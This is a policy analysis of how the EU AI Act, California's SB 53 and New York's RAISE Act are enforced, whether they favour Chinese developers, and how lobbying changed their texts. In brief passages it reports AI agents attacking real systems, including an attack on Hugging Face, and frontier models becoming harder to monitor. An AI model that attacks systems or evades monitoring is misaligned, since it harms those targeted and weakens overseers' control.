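Mätzler describes the Commission's supervision before its enforcement powers began in August 2026 as "very cooperative". He dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a date, but his fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv that week that the Commission had just used its powers for the first time.

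The requests could change behavior even without a fine, because a company has to gather evidence to answer them. According to Mätzler, the Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, drafted the documentation and, where necessary, appointed a representative. A firm that had done none of this would have had to start quickly.

Checking the answers will be harder. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If ten companies had models with systemic risk, that would be fewer than four people for each, and some of those companies release several models a year. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. It has also opened channels for whistleblowers, public complaints and firms that build on other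 companies' models, which could help it decide what to investigate.

Besides requesting information and imposing fines, the Office can evaluate a model, require access to it and order a company to fix a problem (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of it going further than requesting information.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July was an early test of the duty to report incidents. Benifei, one of the negotiators of the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, 高 reports. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

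In Australia, where no AI law required a report, OpenAI took until September to disclose the Medicare breach. A rough comparison with its faster response to the attack on Hugging Face suggests that a legal duty speeds up reporting. But that attack was also far more serious and soon became public, so OpenAI had other reasons to act faster.

According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The answers should be some of the most direct evidence yet of whether companies have changed what they do, although the Commission may not publish them.

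An open letter to EU leaders from three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, asked that the Commission be ready to follow its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. With its present staff, the Office could probably investigate one or two companies in depth but not all of them at once.

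### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so there is little company practice to judge. Ziosi and her co-authors explain in the Carnegie Endowment's November report that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. It relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies some means of verifying their claims. By that standard, the law could succeed even if it made no laboratory safer at first, provided officials learned enough to write better rules.

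The report is mainly a guide to carrying out the law, and its advice suggests that trusting companies has been easier than verifying what they do. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step", but says that California must still get better at evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The lack of incident information is a real weakness, because the law probably wouldn't require an incident like the Medicare breach to be reported. The report's writers know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it. Since working on the report, one has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

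Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year, but only from January 2027. There also appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

Companies have been accused of breaking their own frameworks, which SB 53 penalises. The most detailed accusation concerns the safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that could also act independently over long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

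OpenAI's defence creates a problem even if it was honest. A safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure reliably might never apply. Under SB 53, companies also write the text that the attorney general would have to enforce, so if ambiguity excuses them from their own promises, they have a reason to write vaguely. The Code leaves less room for vague drafting because it requires measurable levels of risk. In its July index, the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

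The same article discusses Google's 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities, and a jump of that size seems to qualify. But solving puzzles isn't dangerous in itself, so Google could argue that the promise covers only abilities related to severe risks.

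No independent body settles disputes of this kind before a company releases a model. The attorney general can act afterwards, but would need to know what happened inside the company. Kodama and Chen explain that an older California law forbids employers to retaliate against any employee in the state who reports a suspected violation, which now includes a breach of the company's published safety policy. Since 2026, under SB 53, an employee who reveals that a large developer skipped a promised test is reporting a breach of the law, rather than just a broken promise, as was usually the case before.

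## Whether the rules favour foreign developers

California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework only if the company is within the state's legal reach. Many of the best open-weight models come from laboratories in China. Critics complain that binding codes slow the firms that obey them while foreign rivals carry on as before.

This complaint has two versions, which people often conflate. The first is that European rules put Europe at a disadvantage to the United States. Joel Kaplan of Meta said in July 2025 that the EU Code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe and "stunt" European companies that want to build on it. The European companies that asked for a two-year pause blamed "the uncertainty this situation is creating", in a letter quoted in TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. The second is that American rules put American firms at a disadvantage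 to China. Anjney Midha, for example, objected to New York's RAISE Act on the ground that America's adversaries were "racing ahead".

Evidence for the European version of this argument provides little support for the American one, and vice versa, because Europe's main rivals are American companies that earn a lot of money in Europe, while America's are Chinese laboratories that release their model weights for free. Both versions hold only if the rules burden domestic developers more than foreign ones, either as written or because regulators can't enforce them against foreign developers. The extra burden must also be large enough to slow a domestic developer down or raise its prices, and customers must switch to a foreign model as a result.

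### Foreign developers have the same duties on paper

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, as the law firm Cooley explains. Being foreign doesn't exempt OpenAI or Alibaba from any duty that Mistral has under the Act, and foreign developers must also appoint a representative in the EU. The American state laws don't exempt foreign developers either. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, and California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention nationality.

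The compute thresholds do create a difference, though not a deliberate one. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Suppose it learned from 30 trillion tokens. The share of its parameters that it would have to use at any one time to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk is:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 2.8 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 2%

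For the American threshold of 10^26 operations, the share is about 20%. Moonshot's earlier K2 model used roughly 3%. If K3 is similar, its training took about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which puts it under the EU's strictest duties but none of the state laws. Anthropic must meet California's full duties if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, while a Chinese laboratory that never trains one has no duties there.

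Moonshot's K3 probably wouldn't qualify for the EU's open-source exemption even if it posed no systemic risk. According to Notebookcheck, the model's licence requires anyone who sells access to it and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Meta's Llama licences fail the EU's test because they contain a similar condition.

How far the Act reaches is disputed even for American companies. In October the Commission disclosed formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that legal experts disagree over whether the Act applies to those incidents. Some of the activity took place during internal testing, and the Act mainly concerns models on the market.

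### Regulators struggle to reach Chinese developers

No Chinese developer appears on the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU Code. About 190 organisations had signed the separate EU code on labelling AI-made content by early August, but the Chinese laboratories had not. Zhang Ying, writing for Internet Law Review, found only one Chinese company among those signatories, the computer maker Lenovo.

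Signing is optional, but the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a training-data summary, so the summary is a better test of compliance. The Irish research group AIAL searched for these summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports finding a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei.

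American companies' disclosures had gaps, but publishing a vague summary is still different from publishing nothing. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for the more prominent GPT-5.6 Sol, and it gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency.

Nobody outside the Commission seems to know whether any Chinese developer has answered the AI Office. Most of the Chinese laboratories fit the description of the companies that received its copyright requests in August, but the Office hasn't named the recipients.

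CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act already covers developers outside Europe, but that a model anyone can download can reach Europe without its developer's involvement. It cites DeepSeek as a case where the duty to appoint a representative had little effect once people were copying the weights. When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company, which had no local office, replied that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model.

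The Commission's power over a foreign developer depends on how much the developer has to lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there, and Siemens is building its Qwen models into industrial software, so a fine or an order to restrict a model would threaten Alibaba's European business. A laboratory that only posts weights online may have no assets in Europe for the Commission to seize. The Commission could still ask websites to stop distributing the weights, but it has no practical way to control copies on private servers.

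American states would face the same problem with less leverage, because their penalties are much smaller than the EU's. No state appears to have tried to enforce its frontier law against a Chinese developer. This is still the step with the best evidence, because Chinese developers have the same legal duties in Europe as everyone else, and most have ignored at least one of the easiest to meet.

Weak enforcement against DeepSeek supports American complaints that the rules favour foreign developers more than it supports European ones. The Commission can readily enforce the rules against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so weak enforcement against DeepSeek doesn't explain why Mistral is behind them.

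### Models withheld from Europe

An American company can launch at home and delay or skip a European release, which Mistral cannot do in practice. If that happens often, European businesses have to work with older tools than their American competitors.

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7% in the UK. That makes 68 cases, counting the two markets separately. The researchers attribute 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

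The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The companies' own explanations point to several different laws:

- Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, when Ireland's data protection regulator said it hadn't received enough information.
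- Apple held back its AI features in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and launched them in the EU the following spring.
- Meta withheld a Llama model that could handle images, video and sound in July 2024, because it considered European regulation "unpredictable". Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* notes that the decision came a week after the EU settled the AI Act's deadlines, which made the Act look like the cause. Meta's quarrel at the time was mainly about training on Europeans' data.

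Meta said it would still release that model in the UK, where it found the authorities more accommodating, according to CoinGeek. The two markets have very similar data protection laws, so how regulators apply a law may matter as much as its text. GovAI draws a similar conclusion from the whole dataset, and blames tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

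Most delays were also less serious than readers might assume from the 11% figure. The EU waited for the world's highest-ranked model only once, when Anthropic took 71 days to offer Claude 3 Opus on its European website, and developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases, far more than the average, so one company's decisions account for much of the problem.

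In the first five months of 2026, when the AI Act's duties already applied to new models, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in Europe. But the Commission couldn't impose fines until August, after the study ended, so the result doesn't show how companies will behave now that fines are possible. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, warns that a rigid reading of the Act's copyright provisions could cause new delays, though nobody has yet shown this happening.

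The rules Kaplan complains about can hurt Europe's AI users while helping its AI developers. If Meta keeps a model out of Europe, European companies that wanted to use it lose out, but Mistral has one fewer competitor.

### Whether the burden could slow a laboratory

Complying with the EU Code would cost perhaps $5 million a year on a high estimate, about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Mistral's funding round of September 2025, its largest up to then, raised 1.7 billion euros, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's spending in that quarter. These figures suggest that paperwork is not what keeps Mistral behind, though a fixed cost is a greater burden for small companies, and Europe's laboratories are small.

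Delay is a more serious worry. The EU Code recommends giving outside evaluators 20 business days, or four weeks. CEPS estimates that open-source models match a new frontier capability after about six months. If a laboratory couldn't do anything else during the tests, its lead would shrink from about 26 weeks to 22.

That loss need not grow with each new model. If a company releases every model four weeks late, it stays four weeks behind schedule, and the delay grows only if the company also waits to begin training the next model. American laboratories also use their models internally before release, so their research can continue in the meantime. A safety test that finds a real fault could delay a release much longer, which would benefit a Chinese laboratory that never ran the test, though how often that happens is a guess.

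The timing gives little support to the idea that codes narrowed the gap between Chinese and American AI. DW reports that China was once as much as five years behind the United States and is now only a few months behind. DeepSeek had already alarmed American investors in January 2025, a year before California's law took effect.

US export controls influenced how China caught up by limiting its access to the best chips. DW describes Chinese firms turning to cheaper, "good enough" open models while American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the frontier. Access to chips and money probably matters far more to preserving an American lead than whether Anthropic has to publish a safety framework.

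The size of the American lead over Chinese models depends on the measure. AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked K3 third among model families on several broad benchmarks, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A joint British and American government evaluation found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). American laboratories have released stronger models since July, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind the best American models.

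### Why customers choose Chinese models

Some customers are switching to Chinese models, but mostly for reasons unrelated to safety rules. Zhang Ying reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, and that Lindy, which makes AI assistants, cut its running costs by about 95% by replacing Claude with DeepSeek-V4.

Compliance costs can't explain differences of that size. Suppose a business pays $100,000 a year to an American laboratory with $50 billion in revenue. If the laboratory recovers $5 million of compliance costs from its customers in proportion to their spending, this business pays $10 of it. Switching to a model that costs 92% less would save the business $92,000. Repealing every code of conduct would barely change the American model's price.

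Customers also like being able to run a model on their own hardware, where no foreign government can cut them off. The US order that led Anthropic to pull Fable 5 in June made a strong impression in Europe. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could switch off access overnight, the AI companies would suffer as well as their European customers. GovAI now thinks American national security policy may be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. The government rule that pushed customers towards China was therefore an export control, and neither California's law nor the EU Code contains anything like it.

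Safeguards could still drive some customers away. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists K3's lack of guardrails among the features that delighted technologists. If rules require American companies to block more requests, customers annoyed by refusals may choose a model that blocks fewer. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many customers leave for that reason.

Supporters of regulation expect the opposite effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, argues that good rules build the trust that innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). A bank may well prefer a supplier whose safety reports it can show to an auditor. But no sales figures support this either, and even the EU's own agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure (Ofonagoro, 2026, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*).

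### Market access as a lever

Companies that want European customers badly enough will follow European rules, and may follow them everywhere to avoid running two versions of a product. The EU's privacy law had this effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI companies around the world still use its terms in their privacy policies. The AI Act had little visible effect on these policies by November 2025, and Mistral was the only provider that explicitly mentioned it. However, privacy policies are unlikely to show much of a safety law's effect, and fines under the Act were still nine months away.

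Small markets have less leverage over foreign developers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies might leave the UK rather than meet requirements they don't already follow. They are much less likely to leave the EU market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Regulators have less leverage over a developer that gives its weights away. Chinese laboratories also face rules at home. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public in China have had to register them and pass security assessments. They must also label AI-made content. These rules are largely about political control and don't apply to services offered only abroad, but complying with them takes time and staff. China's internet regulator has also opened an investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic, according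 to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026).

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was weighing export controls on Chinese AI, including open weights. Zhang thinks this puts the laboratories in a difficult position, because pursuing the European market could lead to restrictions at home, while staying out would make European compliance more expensive and leave them without a say in the rules. It is too simple to describe Chinese firms as unregulated competitors of regulated American ones, although China's rules do little to make K3 safer for Americans who download it.

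### The July debate over restricting Chinese models

If American rules can't reach Chinese developers, Washington could instead restrict Americans' use of their models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials considered four plans to do this in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked them all. The plans were revived because of K3. The effects in the table's last column are estimates.

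| Plan | How it would work | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Americans would need a licence to deal with listed Chinese laboratories | Strong on contracts and paid access, uncertain on free downloads |
| Official warning | Security agencies would advise against Chinese models | Cautious companies would stop using them |
| Liability for hosts | US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and paid for breaches | Close to a ban, since few could give the guarantee |
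| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department would use its existing powers against Chinese open models | Depends on wording that nobody has published |

The administration defended open weights in general but accused Moonshot of building K3 by covertly copying Fable through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that developers in both countries use distillation widely (CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes the statement).

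Much of the American industry opposed restrictions, most visibly in July's open-weight letter. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips to everyone who runs open-source models, said excellent ones "should be used". Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares open models to Linux, which became the foundation of much of the internet. Masnick fears that limits on open weights would guarantee that the world builds the next such foundation on non-American tools. By his argument, the limits would benefit the foreign developers they are aimed at.

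A ban would also be hard to enforce, since anyone who already has the file can copy it. The White House left open models out of the testing framework it settled in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies cooperate to stay on good terms with the government and that "China doesn't care about that". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the omission could help Chinese open models. However, the framework is voluntary, so an American company that finds it too slow can decline to take part.

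In July, Uren thought Entity List action seemed certain. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it still hadn't happened by mid-October and describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation. As one such defence, Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract Claude's reasoning.

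Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes making access to the American market depend on the same safety tests for every model, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That would remove the legal advantage American firms complain about without shielding them from cheaper competition. The rule couldn't stop someone from running an untested copy at home, but most businesses get large models from cloud companies, which American regulators can easily reach. The licence for Moonshot's K3 already requires the biggest of those companies to negotiate with Moonshot. If cloud companies could offer only tested models, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to submit K3 for testing, even with no office in the United States.

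## What companies lobbied for and what changed in the rules

Companies began responding to binding codes early, while they could still influence the text. The EU Code went through four versions between November 2024 and July 2025. California's legislature replaced a vetoed bill with a milder one, and New York's governor rewrote a bill that the legislature had passed. In each place, the final text requires less of large developers in several respects than an earlier version did.

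That pattern is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it. For example, the EU's drafters dropped their target for engineering hours on safety tests after Brundage, who favours more outside scrutiny, objected to it. The companies subject to the target presumably opposed it too, and the drafters may have had their own doubts. The evidence is stronger in California, where officials themselves said they changed a rule to satisfy its opponents.

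### Access to the EU's drafters

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU Code in four working groups. Their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) says that they might add, remove or modify measures after hearing from stakeholders. By the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), they had received 427 submissions to an opening consultation and 354 responses to the first draft. They wrote that the AI Office had chosen them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests, and that they were looking for compromises between model providers, civil society and others. They also listed special workshops for model providers as part of the process.

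Those workshops drew the most criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, investigated them in *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. They found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and crowded plenaries, where they couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance for other participants to vote on. Sources said the organisers had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible.

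Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but a company can make its case much better in a small workshop than in a plenary where most people can't speak. Some separate access is reasonable, since developers know best how they test their models. Withholding the minutes is harder to justify, because the other participants couldn't answer arguments they hadn't heard.

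The drafting seems to have become less open towards the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) claimed that a few leading American companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz is a former Commission official, but this was an opinion article that didn't name the companies or give its evidence. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, reported that experts from the working groups also complained of a loss of transparency from around the third draft. Torchio and Goodger nevertheless thought that the Commission had managed most of the process skilfully.

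Companies also had leverage because the Code was optional. A code that no leading developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so a threat not to sign could sway it more than a good argument. Meta's top lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. The US mission to the EU added to the pressure that spring with a letter opposing the Code (Euronews, 2025).

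Campaigners also complained about the consultants who supported the drafting. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* in June that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. The consortium's third member, the think tank CEPS, has Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying corporate members.

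Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice, but the campaigners' report gives no example of a consultant favouring a client.

### Three disputed parts of the EU Code

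The table follows outside assessment, the list of risks and one of the copyright measures through the four versions.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of risks | Included | Included | Included | Included, with exceptions |
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination moves to an optional list | Four, without discrimination |
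| Copyright in datasets from other firms | Due diligence | Due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain information | Copyright measures mostly limited to web crawling |

The revision on discrimination most closely matches what companies asked for. The second draft required companies to assess the risk that a model would cause large-scale illegal discrimination, for example through automated decisions about many people. Google and Microsoft each sent EU member states a paper asking for this assessment to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two papers used identical wording. Under the third draft, a company had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

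The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or used the same source. It doesn't show that the drafters acted on their request, because the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much simpler software, such as a hiring program, can also discriminate. Still, the companies got a lasting result. The final Code drops the two-tier list, which Torchio and Goodger welcome, but signatories must still automatically consider the four named risks, while they decide for themselves whether others are systemic. Torchio and Goodger want a future revision to add discrimination to the named risks.

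Companies fought hardest over copyright. A source at a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft objected that they would have to prove their own compliance, which reversed the usual burden of proof. The third draft replaced "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other firms with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

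Corporate Europe Observatory also complains that the third draft replaced a ban on infringing uses with reasonable efforts to limit infringing output. But the second draft required companies to put that ban in their terms of use, and a separate measure already required only "best efforts" to stop models from reproducing protected works. "Reasonable efforts" is weaker than "best efforts", but the change was much smaller than the group suggests.

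The second draft had 11 copyright measures, and the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) counts five in the final Code. Some measures were merged, which explains part of the drop, but the loss of scope is more important. Torchio and Goodger find that the main restrictions cover data that companies collect by crawling the web, but not data from other sources, such as what users post on a company's own platform. They also think the final Code still reverses the burden of proof. If they are right, Google and Microsoft lost on one of their main objections.

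All four versions of the Code kept outside assessment. The final version makes an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. This idea appeared seven months earlier in the second draft, which suggested that such models might need less thorough assessment. Company comments on the first draft could have prompted it. Torchio and Goodger expect the exception to matter little, because developers like to present each new model as a big advance. They worry more that a developer can wait until release to send the AI Office its full report, by which time it may be too late to prevent harm.

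The final version also dropped the separate commitment to protect whistleblowers and the requirement that companies assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. The campaigners' investigation came out before the final version, so it doesn't link these last cuts to any company's request.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and prohibited them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has neither rule and relies on disclosure instead. Most of the details in the table come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the official analysis that legislators received just before the final vote.

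| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Earlier version of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Financial test for the main duties | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
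| Who could change the definitions | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature |

For a model that cost $140 million in computing, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum is $1 million in either case. These figures slightly overstate how much stricter SB 1047 was, because its large penalties applied only if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat, while a company can owe SB 53's penalty just for failing to publish a document.

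The veto explains much of the difference between the two bills. Senator Wiener, who wrote both, needed a text that Governor Newsom would sign. Newsom had asked a working group of experts for advice, and the group favoured transparency, which is probably why SB 53 began without a shutdown rule.

SB 53 became weaker after legislators introduced it, and the veto explains these changes less well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes a long list of them to a wish to "address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty by 90%, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, who include many of the outside testers most likely to notice a problem.

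The strongest evidence of industry influence is that legislators removed the audits. This went against the advice of Newsom's working group, which had stressed independent evaluation.

The higher revenue threshold is more puzzling, because some of the main opponents did not want the law to depend on a developer's size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in a joint letter that it should depend on a model's risk instead. They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. The working group had also cautioned against judging developers by their size. Legislators kept the revenue test anyway and raised the threshold fivefold, which helped medium-sized developers but not the very large companies that these associations represent.

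The same associations also asked, without success, for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents, and a clear statement that developers aren't responsible for models that others have substantially modified. They thought confidential summaries of internal risks every three months were too frequent, but that schedule stayed as the default.

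### Who supported and who opposed SB 53

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on either side of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list. The other supporters included:

- the bill's sponsors, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action
- AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research
- unions, including SEIU California and the state's federation of labor unions
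- the University of California, Common Sense Media and several children's and parents' groups
- a few small AI companies, such as Elicit

Five organisations opposed the bill outright: the Business Software Association, Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. Another four would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended further: the three that wrote the joint letter and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers. Some of these positions may have been out of date, since the latest amendments were less than a week old.

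OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft don't appear under their own names. They may still not be neutral, because a company can let a trade association object on its behalf while it says nothing or praises the general aim. Large developers had opposed SB 1047 partly through trade associations. But an association has to satisfy hundreds of members, so its letter is an unreliable guide to what any one of them wants.

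### New York adopts California's terms

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 put its main duties on developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced that test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

The change mainly benefits well-funded companies with few customers. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a startup would have owed the full duties as soon as it trained one such model. Now it owes only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta would face the full duties under either test. The change could leave some companies with revenue above $500 million worse off, because one that spent $80 million training its only frontier model would owe the full duties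 under the new test but not the old one.

Hochul's other amendments did more for the largest developers. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed the annual audit, the whistleblower protections and a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, said in December 2025 that Hochul had gutted the bill.

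Other amendments made the law tougher by adding the registration scheme and the regulator's power to write its own rules. Gluck notes that the amendments also deleted a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, so the law covers less likely catastrophes than the original bill did. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Less is publicly known about who asked Hochul for these changes than about the lobbying in California. Companies may not have needed to ask for each one, because she took much of her text from SB 53, including concessions that opponents had already won in California.

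### Lighter, uniform and heavier duties

Large developers have lobbied in different directions, and several have lobbied in more than one. The table gives examples of what each has asked for since 2024.

| Developer | Lighter duties | Uniform duties | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Called the second draft of the EU Code "regulatory overreach" | No clear example | No clear example |
| Microsoft | Wanted discrimination to be optional and objected to copyright checks in the EU | No clear example | No clear example |
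| Google | Made the same requests as Microsoft | A single US standards body | Testing before release that would become compulsory |
| OpenAI | Wanted simpler EU compliance for small firms | Matching state laws that add up to a national standard | Independent audits and limits on capability |
| Anthropic | Objected to SB 1047's technical mandates | Prefers federal law to a patchwork | Supported SB 53 and wants a regulator that can block releases |

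Most requests for lighter duties came in 2024 and 2025, and most requests for heavier duties came in 2026, after models had become able to hack and agents had attacked real systems. The laws followed a similar pattern. California and New York both removed audit requirements from their bills in 2025, but Illinois passed one in July 2026. By then, OpenAI was asking states to require audits.

A company's official position can also differ from the causes its leaders fund. In November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on AI capabilities with Sam Altman. *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026), reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had also given $25 million to a campaign network that wants to stop states from regulating AI. The two positions are compatible if Brockman wants strict federal rules but no state rules, but the network also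 argues that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China.

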